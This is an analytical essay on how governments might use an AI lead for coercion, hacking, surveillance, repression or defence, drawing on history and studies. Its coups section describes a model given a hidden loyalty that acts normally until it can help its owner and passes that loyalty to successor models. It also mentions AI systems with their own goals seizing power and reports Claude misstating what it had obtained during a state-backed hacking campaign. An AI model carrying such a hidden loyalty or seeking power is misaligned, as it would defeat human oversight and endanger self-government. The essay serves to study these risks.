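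One explanation for why the United States did not do more with its nuclear monopoly is that its arsenal was too small. It had only 13 warheads in 1947 and 50 in 1948. Until mid-1948, only about 30 to 35 bombers could carry them, and a crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble a single bomb. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command in late 1948 and ordered a simulated attack, none of his crews hit the target. By 1949 there were 170 warheads, but the official Harmon Report concluded that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy only 30% to 40% of Soviet industry and might increase the population's will to fight.

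The Soviet army, with an estimated 175 divisions, was another constraint. American officials thought it could overrun continental Europe in about six months. US war plans assumed that American troops would retreat at first while bombers attacked Soviet industry, and that a long ground war might follow. The United States could therefore have lost the allies it was trying to protect if it had issued an ultimatum.

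American leaders also had moral and political objections to striking first. Truman wrote that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace". Gentile warns against reading too much into such recollections, because American plans at the time were designed to win a war, not just to deter one. Although Truman objected to starting a war, in September 1948 he approved a policy of being ready to use atomic weapons if one came.

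These explanations are hard to separate because they all applied at once. The arsenal grew quickly in 1949, but the Soviet Union tested its own bomb that August, which left little time to see whether a larger arsenal would make US leaders bolder. The Joint Chiefs' interest in a first strike suggests that another president might have chosen differently, though he would have faced the same Soviet army. The US nuclear monopoly shows that a state can hold back when attacking would do it serious harm, but it is much weaker evidence that a state would hold back if AI let it attack with little harm to itself.

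The comparison with AI has other limits. Governments controlled nuclear technology, but private companies develop most AI, and it spreads easily across borders. Hindustan Times, summarising New York Times reporting, says that American experts put China at most about six months behind the United States in leading models, so the United States is far from having a monopoly. Everyone had seen what happened to Hiroshima, whereas researchers often discover what a model can do only after it is in use. A government can also use AI to cause small harms, such as disrupting a port for a day, so moral objections to mass killing might not restrain it.

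### The record of compellent threats

*Standoffs*, a chapter of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), offers a broader historical test of whether power makes threats work. Sechser and Fuhrmann examined 210 threats made between 1918 and 2001, taken from a list that Sechser had compiled for *Militarized Compellent Threats*. In each case, at least one state demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

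| Comparison | Success with the nuclear advantage | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| The challenger has nuclear weapons | 20% | 32% |
| The challenger has them and the target does not | 16% | 33% |
| The challenger has nuclear weapons, adjusted for stakes, conventional strength and other factors | 29% | 41% |

The study found no evidence that nuclear weapons make threats more effective. The gap in the last row is not statistically significant, so it does not show that they make threats less effective either. The result was much the same when the authors counted partial compliance as success or left out threats made before 1945.

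Sechser and Fuhrmann think a nuclear threat is rarely believable because a nuclear attack would not achieve most of what the state making it wants. An attack cannot free hostages or capture a city intact, and it would turn much of the world against the attacker. In 1968 the United States could not make North Korea release the USS Pueblo, a captured spy ship, even though giving it up would have done little harm to North Korea's security.

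Nuclear states had only ten successes, and three of them were the same event, in which the United States, Britain and France jointly compelled the Serbs to withdraw heavy weapons from around Sarajevo. The data include a separate entry for each country. Joint failures also appear several times, and Sechser and Fuhrmann report that using only the main challenger in each case hardly changes the findings.

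Matthew Kroenig, by contrast, studied 20 crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons and found that the side with more of them was more likely to prevail. In a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, he says the finding holds up across many statistical tests and points out that scholars have long accepted his data. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that about 85% of the crises in that data set contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, American aircraft carried Belgian troops to rescue hostages in the Congo. The data set lists this as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although the United States had not threatened the Soviet Union. Kroenig's result may therefore be some evidence of who does well in crises, but not much evidence of whether threats work.

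A more serious objection is that strong states may ask for more. Another post on Duck of Minerva gives an invented example in which strong states demand 90% of a disputed good, weak states demand 30%, and targets accept half the demands in each group. The success rates are equal, but strong states gain an average of 45% of the good through accepted demands, and weak states 15%. Sechser and Fuhrmann's data partly answer this objection, because only 51% of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72% for other states. But these figures show what kinds of demands states made, not how much of the disputed good they wanted.

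Kyle Beardsley raises a related problem in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*. Ambitious states and states in dangerous regions are more likely to build nuclear weapons, so nuclear-armed states may face tougher opponents.

Downes and Glaser object that most of these cases had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. They find only ten explicit or implied nuclear threats since 1945 that were meant to compel a state to change its behavior, and consider three of them plausible successes: against Japan in 1945, during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, and in the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969. They argue that a state which expects a nuclear threat will usually back down early unless it cares a great deal about the dispute, so the states that do face threats tend to be determined opponents. A surprise threat, as against Japan, has a better chance because the target did not account for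 the weapon when it decided to fight.

This record gives a government little reason to think that a large AI lead would reliably make other states obey. We cannot use it to estimate how much leverage the lead would give, because states that expected to lose may have conceded before anyone threatened them.

### Pressure that depends on AI

Threats backed by AI could be more believable than nuclear threats because the coercer would lose less by carrying them out. But many of them would depend on secret access to the target's systems, and the coercer could lose that access by revealing it to make the threat believable.

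Suppose a government's hackers have found 20 ways into the control systems of a rival's power grid. If the government only claims that it can turn off the electricity, the rival may think it is bluffing. If it causes a short blackout to prove it, the rival's engineers will know what to look for. If they then close 16 of the 20 openings, the government will have lost most of its leverage before the rival has conceded anything. Japan, by contrast, could not fix its vulnerability to atomic bombs after Hiroshima.

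An AI lead could reduce this problem if the coercer found new vulnerabilities faster than the rival fixed old ones. It could then reveal some as proof and still have others to use. But a rival only a few months behind might soon be able to find many of the same vulnerabilities itself, especially since it can inspect its own networks from the inside.

The promise to stop is even harder to make believable, because the rival cannot easily tell whether the intruders have left or are waiting to make another demand.

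In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025) also doubts that cyberattacks would be powerful enough. Russia has had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine, but its cyberattacks have not disabled Ukrainian society. Even an attacker with AGI would have no reliable way into systems not connected to outside networks. However, Weisiger thinks cyberwarfare is where AGI is most likely to outperform people by a wide margin, so past failures may be weaker evidence about AGI than about human hackers.

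A government that supplies another country with AI has a more open kind of leverage. The American order of June 2026 against Fable and Mythos had no coercive purpose that is publicly known, but it showed foreign customers how quickly a model could disappear. These are rough comparisons of the main forms of pressure:

| Means of pressure | Does the target know the threat is real? | What can it do once warned? | Can it tell when the pressure ends? |
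|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden access to infrastructure | Usually only after a demonstration | Search for the openings and close them | Hardly |
| Cutting off models | Yes | Switch to another model, often within months | Yes, service returns |
| Cutting off chips | Yes | Stockpile, smuggle, or build factories over years | Yes, deliveries resume |
| Covert political interference | Often not | Expose it | Hardly |

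Chips probably give the United States more lasting leverage over China than models do. The experts cited by Hindustan Times think China is months behind in models but several years behind in making advanced chips. Cutting off chips would work slowly, though, because existing data centres would keep running. Cutting off a model that a country's hospitals or banks use every day would do harm at once, but many countries could switch to Chinese models.

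A cut-off can compel a state only if complying would end the cut-off. If the United States withholds chips to keep China behind, regardless of what China does, China has nothing to gain by making concessions. The Trump administration has repeatedly changed its position on selling advanced Nvidia chips to China, and a former Biden administration official calls its export policy "incoherent". A Chinese leader considering a concession in return for chips would have to consider that the United States might change its position again.

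A government might use AI to interfere covertly in another country's politics by spreading false stories or helping a friendly candidate. Persuasion experiments give some idea of what such systems can do. If the target does not know who is responsible or what they want, it cannot comply as it could with an open threat. Weisiger expects people to resist more strongly if they believe they are seeing a foreign AI's propaganda, so interference could make later demands harder to accept.

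### State hacking with frontier models

The public evidence on what governments have done with these models mostly concerns espionage and testing. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The hackers succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained secret information that was already public.

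The US National Security Agency is testing Anthropic's Mythos despite the Pentagon's wider restrictions on the company, according to Hindustan Times. Officials said the agency uses the model to find weaknesses in American military networks and in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The agency is still trying to find out whether Mythos could break into the best-protected foreign networks. One former senior official compared giving up the model to "unilateral disarmament".

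The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests the hacking abilities of frontier models, sometimes before their release. These tests measure what a model can do in a controlled setting, not how governments have used it. A government that used a model to put pressure on another state would have to make sure it attacked only its assigned targets. If it also attacked something else, a threat meant to be limited could look like a much larger attack.

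Neither the Chinese campaign nor the American testing is known to have involved a demand. Spies usually want to stay hidden, but the access they gain for espionage may also allow sabotage. Chinese hackers have penetrated American communications and infrastructure networks in the Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon campaigns. A government that finds such intruders in its power grid has to guess whether they came to collect information, prepare for a war or gain leverage for a later demand.

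### How pressure could turn into a catastrophe

Threats often fail. Most failed threats lead to nothing worse than embarrassment, but Borghard (2021), in *Strategies of Coercion are Effective*, warns that failure can lead to escalation that neither side intended. The danger is greatest when the target thinks it has nothing left to lose by fighting.

In October 1950, American forces crossed the 38th parallel into North Korea. The political scientist Thomas Christensen argues that this convinced Mao that war with the United States was inevitable, whatever assurances Washington gave. China entered the Korean War soon afterwards. In 1917, Germany resumed submarine attacks on American ships partly because its leaders believed the United States would join the war anyway. In terms of the formula above, q had risen close to p, and a stronger threat would have made little difference.

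A nuclear-armed state in this position could threaten to use its weapons. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can put only limited pressure on Russia over the issues Russians care about most. A state leading in AI that ignored this limit might discover it only after a nuclear exchange had begun. Cyberattacks are especially risky if they reach networks that also serve nuclear command, because the target could mistake them for the start of a disarming strike.

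A coercer may also misjudge how its threat will affect the target. *Coercion and Provocation* examines cases in which threats or force seem to have made the target more determined, possibly because giving in would have damaged its reputation or honour. A short blackout meant as a demonstration might therefore turn the public against any concession, particularly if people died in hospitals. The coercer might then cause a longer blackout, expecting the target to give in this time.

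Repeated demands can lead to war even if each one is small. Suppose each concession costs the target 10, and there is a chance r that another demand of the same size will follow. If the target always gives in, its total expected cost is

10 / (1 − r)

If r is 20%, the total is 12.5, but if r is 80%, it is 50. A target that would lose 40 by fighting would therefore give in when r is 20% and fight when r is 80%, even though both coercers had asked for the same thing. The second coercer might not expect such a small demand to lead to war. If each concession also weakened the target, it would have even more reason to fight early.

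A limited demand is safer because the target can comply and still defend itself afterwards. A government might demand that a rival remove its hackers from a particular network, and offer to restore chip deliveries once independent engineers had confirmed they were gone. If the rival refused, both sides could go on much as before. A demand for submission, such as handing over all nuclear weapons or accepting a new government, leaves the target unable to enforce whatever it is promised in return. Some strategists in the survey by Amadori and colleagues want the country leading in AI to threaten a strike to stop every other AI programme. A rival might see this as a demand for submission too if it expected the leading country to gain permanent control while other programmes were stopped.

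If the targeted state gave in to a demand for submission, its people could permanently lose the ability to govern themselves, even without a war.

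## Surveillance, repression and seizure of power at home

A country's own rulers can also take away its people's ability to govern themselves. A government could use AI to find and punish its opponents, or a small group could use it to take over the government.

No ruler can suppress a country alone. He needs people to report what others are saying, guard the prisons and, if necessary, shoot. He also needs people to pay taxes and keep the electricity running. All of them can refuse, and refusal has ended several regimes. In March 1920 rebel soldiers occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Workers went on strike, officials ignored his orders, the central bank refused him money, and he gave up after four days. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners wanted a KGB special unit to storm the Russian parliament. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days of its start.

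In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006. About 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan think one reason is that large peaceful movements are better at winning over soldiers and officials.

Refusing orders does not always prevent repression. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian would not lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government replaced him, and the army killed hundreds of people, perhaps many more.

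The more people a ruler needs to carry out an order, the more likely it is to fail. Suppose each person has a 5% chance of refusing, and one refusal stops the order. An order that needs 50 people would then succeed only 8% of the time, compared with 77% for one that needs five. Real rulers can replace those who refuse, as Xu's case shows, though one refusal can also encourage others.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that this need for people limits how repressive today's autocracies can be, because most people will refuse orders they find too inhumane. An autocracy that relied on AI instead would not have that limit. The need for people may also help explain why democracy spread. According to 80,000 Hours, industrial countries needed educated and empowered citizens to use new technology and stay competitive, and AGI could reverse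 this.

### How AI could remove the need for people

Mass surveillance used to take a lot of labour. By 1989 the East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and well over 100,000 informers in a country of 16 million, and it still collected more than it could read. A language model could read every message sent in a country, with no need for informers.

AI could take over the administrative work of repression, such as drawing up lists of suspects, freezing bank accounts and cancelling passports. Replacing the clerks who do this work would remove the chance that one of them deliberately loses a file or warns a friend.

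The ruler could also stop depending on workers. If AI and robots produced most of a country's output, the government could fund itself from that output, and a general strike like the one against Kapp would do it little harm. Amodei worries that democracy depends partly on the economy needing the population as a whole. Rulers who live on oil revenue already depend less on their taxpayers. But Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, so a democracy that already has strong institutions can survive its citizens losing this leverage.

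AI would probably take over the use of force last, because robots that can police a city are harder to build than software that reads messages. Until then the ruler would still need soldiers, but AI could watch them too. An officer thinking of refusing an order usually wants to know whether others will join him, and AI could detect his attempts to ask them.

In an example by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, 100 people are all angry enough to protest under the right conditions. One will protest alone, another will join if one person is already protesting, another if two are, and so on, so all 100 end up in the street. If the police detain the person who would have joined first, the protest never grows beyond one person, although the other 98 are as angry as before. Surveillance could therefore prevent a large protest with very few arrests. But the police would have to pick the right people,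 and nobody's willingness to join is visible in advance.

### Amodei's four tools

Amodei's January 2026 essay describes four uses of AI that he thinks tend to favour autocracy. The middle column below compares each use with the people who do that work now.

| Tool | Whom it could replace | Amodei's rule for democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous weapons | Soldiers and riot police | Allowed for defence, with great caution and oversight |
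| Surveillance | Informers and secret police | Never on a mass scale at home |
| Propaganda | Party activists, loyal journalists | Never on a mass scale at home |
| Strategic advice | Ministers, generals and advisers | Allowed, with close scrutiny |

He imagines millions or even billions of armed drones that could defeat a foreign army or follow every citizen. A surveillance system could list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly. He expects propaganda to use personal AI companions that get to know someone over years and gradually shape their opinions. The adviser, which he calls a "virtual Bismarck", could work out how to combine the other three.

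Amodei wants democracies to use AI for national defence in every way that does not make them resemble the autocracies they oppose. He supports giving AI to their armed forces and intelligence services, and opposes selling advanced chips to China. His main fear about AI weapons is that a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He therefore suggests that branches of government other than the executive might help oversee such systems.

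Amodei also doubts that existing law is enough. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches, but he thinks it would probably allow the government to record conversations on street corners. Such recordings used to be nearly useless in bulk because nobody could listen to them all. AI could transcribe them and work out the loyalties of most citizens. He would support new legislation against this, or even a constitutional amendment.

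Some critics point to Amodei's commercial interests. Quartz described the warning as coming from "a podium built out of venture capital". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun accuses Anthropic of exaggerating risks to win rules that would hurt its competitors, especially those with open models. David Sacks, then advising President Trump on AI, made a similar accusation. The article also notes that Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and supplied Claude through Palantir, whose software US immigration officers use to track down migrants. It finds no direct breach of Amodei's rules, but warns that his products could still strengthen autocracy at home.

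Amodei rejects the charge of fearmongering. Fortune (2026) points out that he has warned of catastrophic risks for years, and his essay lists AI companies, implicitly including his own, among the possible threats. Anthropic's later dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance terms suggests that the limits it sets are more than marketing. His interests give more reason to be cautious about advice that would bring Anthropic customers, such as arming democracies with AI, than about advice that would lose it customers.

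Other critics reject dividing the world into democracies and autocracies. An article in Current Affairs, *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, calls this view "Manichean" and argues that it leads to an arms race. The article also argues that the threat of Chinese repression is a strange justification for American weapons, since Amodei concedes that the Chinese people would suffer most from that repression. Amodei would presumably answer that, with a large enough lead, China could dominate other countries too.

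His line is difficult to maintain in practice because it distinguishes between targets more than between tools. He wants democratic intelligence services to weaken autocracies from the inside, but software that can read a foreign population's messages can also read citizens' messages. Whether a democracy respects the line depends on who can change the software's target and who would notice the change.

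### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence on whether such tools work comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied how local police forces bought facial-recognition software and what happened to unrest afterwards. They matched episodes of unrest in GDELT, a database of events in the news, with government purchasing records. The data included 9,267 episodes between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million contracts, of which 28,023 were between facial-recognition companies and police or other security agencies (ScienceBlog, *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*).

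Police forces bought more AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a unit of local government) rose by one standard deviation, AI purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

Determining whether the software reduced unrest was harder. The police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if AI causes protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which the police cannot control. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, local weather affects whether people protest. The researchers compared the effect of weather that favours unrest in prefectures with more police AI and in those with less.

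A one standard deviation increase in such weather raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations where the police had an average amount of AI, but by only about 0.69, or a quarter less, where they had one standard deviation more AI. The estimated reduction was about half where the police had bought both AI and cameras, but cameras alone brought no reduction.

The main estimate for AI alone is imprecise, with a statistical range from almost no reduction to about half. The weather was close to random, but the amount of AI was not, so some other feature of the prefectures could explain the result. To test one such possibility, the researchers looked at AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and state banks, and found no clear effect on unrest. That makes it less likely that the results merely reflect better-run local governments, and suggests that who uses the technology,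 and for what, matters more than whether it is present.

Police forces that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is a small example of a government needing fewer people to keep control, though the desk officers could still refuse orders.

The purchases also helped the industry. Two years after its first contract with police in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about 49% more software products, including products for private customers. Such companies were also about three times as likely to start exporting. Police contracts therefore helped fund technology that could strengthen repression at home and abroad.

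Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Their main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40% of the police AI contracts in Xinjiang, where repression has been especially severe. The data also end before language models became good at reading messages, so the effect of the surveillance Amodei describes could be much larger.

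### How well AI can change minds

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in a series of experiments with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The conversations typically took 14 minutes. The human persuaders included fundraisers and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions. The best persuaders could win £1,000.

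The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a non-political topic, and AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. AI still had a 4.1-point advantage after the debaters had trained against it for about eight hours. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people, depending on the group.

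AI was probably more persuasive than the trained debaters because it could write so much so quickly. It averaged 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited it to about human length and speed, it did no better than the debaters and made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, which would be useful for propaganda.

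But most of the effect wore off. The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. AI had also increased the amount of a £1 bonus that people gave to charity, relative to a control group, by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers had, but it had no detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

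These results fall far short of the brainwashing that Amodei fears. The participants were paid volunteers discussing ordinary issues, and they could leave after two exchanges. A government could repeat its message every day for years and silence anyone who contradicted it. Nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

In a crisis, a ruler might need soldiers to obey for only one night, so an effect that fades within ten months could still be enough. But the experiments are weak evidence about that case, because a soldier who is asked to fire on a crowd has far more at stake than someone deciding what to do with £1.

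Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that power may go to whoever supplies persuasive AI, because the supplier can decide which positions a model will argue for. A government that directed its AI companies could make that decision for everyone who uses their chatbots.

### How a small group could seize power

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over a state without the broad support a coup needs today. The group might be a president and a few aides, some generals, or the leaders of an AI company. The paper describes three ways AI makes this easier.

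A leader already in power could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. He could defend each step as a way to save money or react faster to an enemy. Courts and parliaments would still exist, but if he defied them, nobody in the chain of command would take their side.

Someone with access to a model during its development could give it a hidden loyalty to them. The model would behave normally until it had a chance to help that person. If the army, the police and the ministries all used the model, people who would never join a coup could unknowingly help to prepare one by approving budgets and installing software. If the model helped to build its successor, it might also pass the loyalty on.

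Exclusive access could have a similar effect without any hidden loyalty. If a few people controlled the only system of its kind, they could have thousands of copies plan, hack and persuade for them while their opponents had only older systems. A short lead might be enough, because coups usually take days. The two-month head start that some American firms had with Mythos would have been long enough, though there is no sign the model could have helped anyone take over a country.

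These dangers could reinforce each other. A company's leaders might use their exclusive access to its AI to help a president win an election, and the president might then order the armed forces to adopt the company's systems. The armed forces would depend on a model that only the company understood.

The most immediate obstacle would be other powerful people. The political scientist Milan Svolik found that insiders removed about two thirds of the dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Generals and ministers would have good reason to stop a leader before he could replace them. They might fail if he replaced them gradually, or if each thought that only the others would lose their jobs.

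The plotters would also depend on the people who keep the systems running. A leader who replaced 100,000 soldiers with machines might still need a few hundred engineers, who are much easier to pay and watch than an army. If he used foreign models or chips, he would depend on a foreign government instead of his own citizens.

Leaders who used AI to seize power would have to trust it to take control for them and could not easily use people to keep it in check. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* argues that this would make it much easier for AI systems with goals of their own to take power instead.

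Surveillance systems would also flag people who aren't resisting. Suppose a country has 50 million people, of whom 5,000 are organising resistance. A system that finds 90% of the organisers and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else would produce about 504,500 suspects, of whom fewer than 1% would be organisers. A ruthless government might punish them all, but loyal people have less reason to stay loyal if they are likely to be punished anyway.

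People can also resist despite surveillance. In November 2022, crowds in several Chinese cities gathered at short notice to protest against pandemic lockdowns, although they knew that cameras were everywhere. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, but the protests may not have been decisive, because the infection was already spreading too fast to contain. The police traced and detained some of the protesters. Since those police were human, we can't infer from this case what would happen if the police were machines.

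A coup of this kind therefore looks unlikely while armies and ministries consist mostly of people. The danger would grow as governments automated these institutions, particularly if one person controlled all the new systems.

### Why a lasting tyranny counts as a catastrophe

A government that permanently took away its people's freedom would cause a catastrophe even if it killed few of them, because every later generation would lose its freedom too. Those generations could not vote the government out or overthrow it. They would also have no way to correct its other mistakes, or to stop it if it later decided to starve a region or start a war.

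So far, tyrannies have not lasted. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that this is largely because of succession. A totalitarian regime tries to control almost every part of life, which takes a strongly committed leader. After Stalin and Mao died, their eventual successors found such control too burdensome and relaxed it. A dictator cannot easily tell which of his followers will keep his system going after his death, since all of them have good reason to pretend they will.

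Caplan thought technology might solve the problem of succession, for example by extending a dictator's life or helping him screen possible successors. A dictator could also instruct a loyal AI system to enforce his rules after his death, and the system would not age or change its goals.

If a regime has a 30% chance of softening each time its leader changes, it has a 17% chance of surviving five successions unchanged. If technology cut the chance of softening to 2%, the regime's chance of surviving five successions unchanged would rise to 90%. Its chance of surviving 40 successions, or roughly a thousand years at 25 years each, would still be only about 45%. To become permanent, a tyranny would have to keep the risk of change very close to zero.

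Caplan also argued that free countries help undermine tyrannies, because people living under tyranny can see that life is better elsewhere. He considered a totalitarian world government the most dangerous case, since its people would have no free country to compare it with. He guessed that there was a 5% chance of such a government arising in the next thousand years and lasting for a thousand more. Amodei thinks the danger might not require a single world government. If the world were divided among several autocracies that all had powerful AI, each could repress its own people even if none could defeat the others.

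Even so, there are good reasons to expect such regimes to decay. People who know a system is watching them learn to say what the ruler wants to hear, so the ruler may not find out about a problem until it is severe. East Germany was one of the most closely watched countries in history, yet in October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig while armed police stood by. The Stasi had known about the protests for weeks, but this did not help once the authorities were unwilling to order a massacre. An economy run by frightened managers may also fall behind its rivals, as the Soviet economy did.

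AI would weaken some of these causes of decay more than others. Machines would not hesitate as the authorities in Leipzig did, and a largely automated economy might do well even if people were afraid. But a ruler's system could still learn from false information, and its instructions might not fit conditions nobody had foreseen. So somebody would have to be able to update it, and whoever could do that could also change the regime.

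*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests acting early, because some solutions, such as agreements to share power, only work if people make them before AI transforms the balance of power. A group has much more reason to share power when it might lose everything than when it expects to win everything.

### The same cameras under different laws

Suppose two countries have the same camera network, facial-recognition software and model for reading messages. In Country A, the police need a judge's warrant to search for anyone, and the courts keep the record of searches on their own computers. The system deletes footage after 30 days, and using the system to find out someone's political views is a crime. In Country B, the interior minister can order any search, and nobody outside the ministry sees the record.

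In each of two hypothetical countries, A and B, 20,000 people protest against fuel prices and one man sets fire to a bus. The police in Country A get a warrant and arrest him, but they don't identify the other protesters. In Country B, the ministry has a list of all the protesters by evening. Within a week, the organisers have lost their jobs, and two army officers who sent sympathetic messages are in prison. Another crowd turns out for the next protest in Country A, but almost nobody does in Country B.

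The technology can still make Country A more dangerous than a country without it. Country A's government would only need to change some permissions to turn the system on its opponents, whereas a government without such a system would need time to build one, and its opponents might notice. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a government in Country A will remove the legal limits and use the system this way. Over 30 years, the chance that this happens at least once is about 26%, compared with nearly 100% in a country where the yearly chance is 20%.

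The limits also need people to enforce them. Amodei notes that AI tools need so few operators that a government might get around the safeguards that now keep its army and intelligence services from turning on the population. In Country A, the courts keep the record of police searches, so a minister who wanted to break the law undetected would need the cooperation of someone in the courts as well as a technician. If the police kept the record themselves, the minister would need only the technician.

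## Defensive and shared uses

A government could use advanced AI to make attacks fail or to give other states less reason to attack. It could repair software, watch for disease outbreaks, check that rivals keep their agreements, slow its AI development to work on safety, or share what it gains. These are among the least dangerous uses in the first section's comparison, but most rely on tools that would also help an attacker.

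### Repairing software before attackers exploit it

Software repair has the best evidence behind it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding security flaws, so they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* lists Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft among the partners. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers.

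By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects itself:

| Stage | Flaws the model rated high or critical |
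|---|---|
| Model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | about 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 flaws include some that maintainers had asked to see before anyone checked them. Maintainers had fixed only about one in seven of the 530. Anthropic expected more patches soon, because developers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But some maintainers were so overloaded that they had asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies repairing their own code were faster, and used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

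The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found something "fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic has a fair reason for secrecy, since publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, but the secrecy means outsiders cannot check most of the figures. Mozilla's fixes are easier to check because Firefox's code is public.

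Even real repairs may not make anyone safer if attackers speed up more than defenders do. In a hypothetical case, attackers used to need 100 days to find a flaw that defenders closed within 60. If AI cuts these times to 10 and 30 days, defenders work twice as fast, but attackers now have 20 days to use the flaw before defenders close it. Anthropic warns of a risky interim period in which people find flaws quickly but patch them slowly.

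Patches to common software benefit everyone who uses it, including a rival's hospitals and banks. Access to Mythos is much narrower, although Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in June. A list of unpatched flaws would also be very useful to an attacker. The National Security Agency's tests of Mythos already include foreign networks.

### Detecting and stopping pandemics

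AI could help against pandemics by spotting outbreaks early, designing vaccines quickly and improving air purification and protective equipment. Amodei supports these uses in *The Adolescence of Technology* but expects only limited results for now, because a germ spreads by itself while a government has to detect it and then organise vaccines and treatment for millions of people. If cases double every four days, detecting an outbreak 12 days earlier leaves an eighth as many cases to contain.

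The evidence for AI's use in biological defence is much thinner than for software. Amodei gives mRNA vaccines as an example of what is possible, but they are older than the models he writes about, and his figures concern the threat. He reports that Anthropic's tests in mid-2025 suggested that models might double or triple the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to making biological weapons. He also cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make genetic material to order supplied the sequence of the 1918 flu. Screening such orders would be a useful defence but would not require advanced AI.

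Vaccines designed faster would also have to wait for slow approval. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei notes that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation. Governments can speed up approval in an emergency, as they did with Covid-19 vaccines. But they have been much less willing to pay in advance for protection against a threat that may never arise, as *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* points out.

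A state that shared its vaccines would benefit too, since an outbreak that continues abroad can return. If it kept them for its own people, its rivals might notice that it would be better protected against a disease it released itself.

### Checking that others keep their promises

States have more reason to sign an arms agreement if they can tell whether the others are keeping it. Software that could help an attacker find missile trucks in satellite images could also count those trucks to check compliance with a treaty. In *Security without dystopia*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2024) proposes "structured transparency", in which a state reveals only what an agreement requires. For example, a monitoring system might confirm that a base has no more than 50 launchers without revealing where they are.

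An agreement on AI itself would be harder to check. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* that no reliable method exists yet. He suggests building checks into the hardware, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. This is still a research proposal, and no working treaty uses it. The experience with biological weapons is discouraging. Ryan (2026) recalls in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that the United States abandoned a decade of work on an inspection system in 2001, and takes this as a reason to start early on AI.

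### Spending a lead on safety

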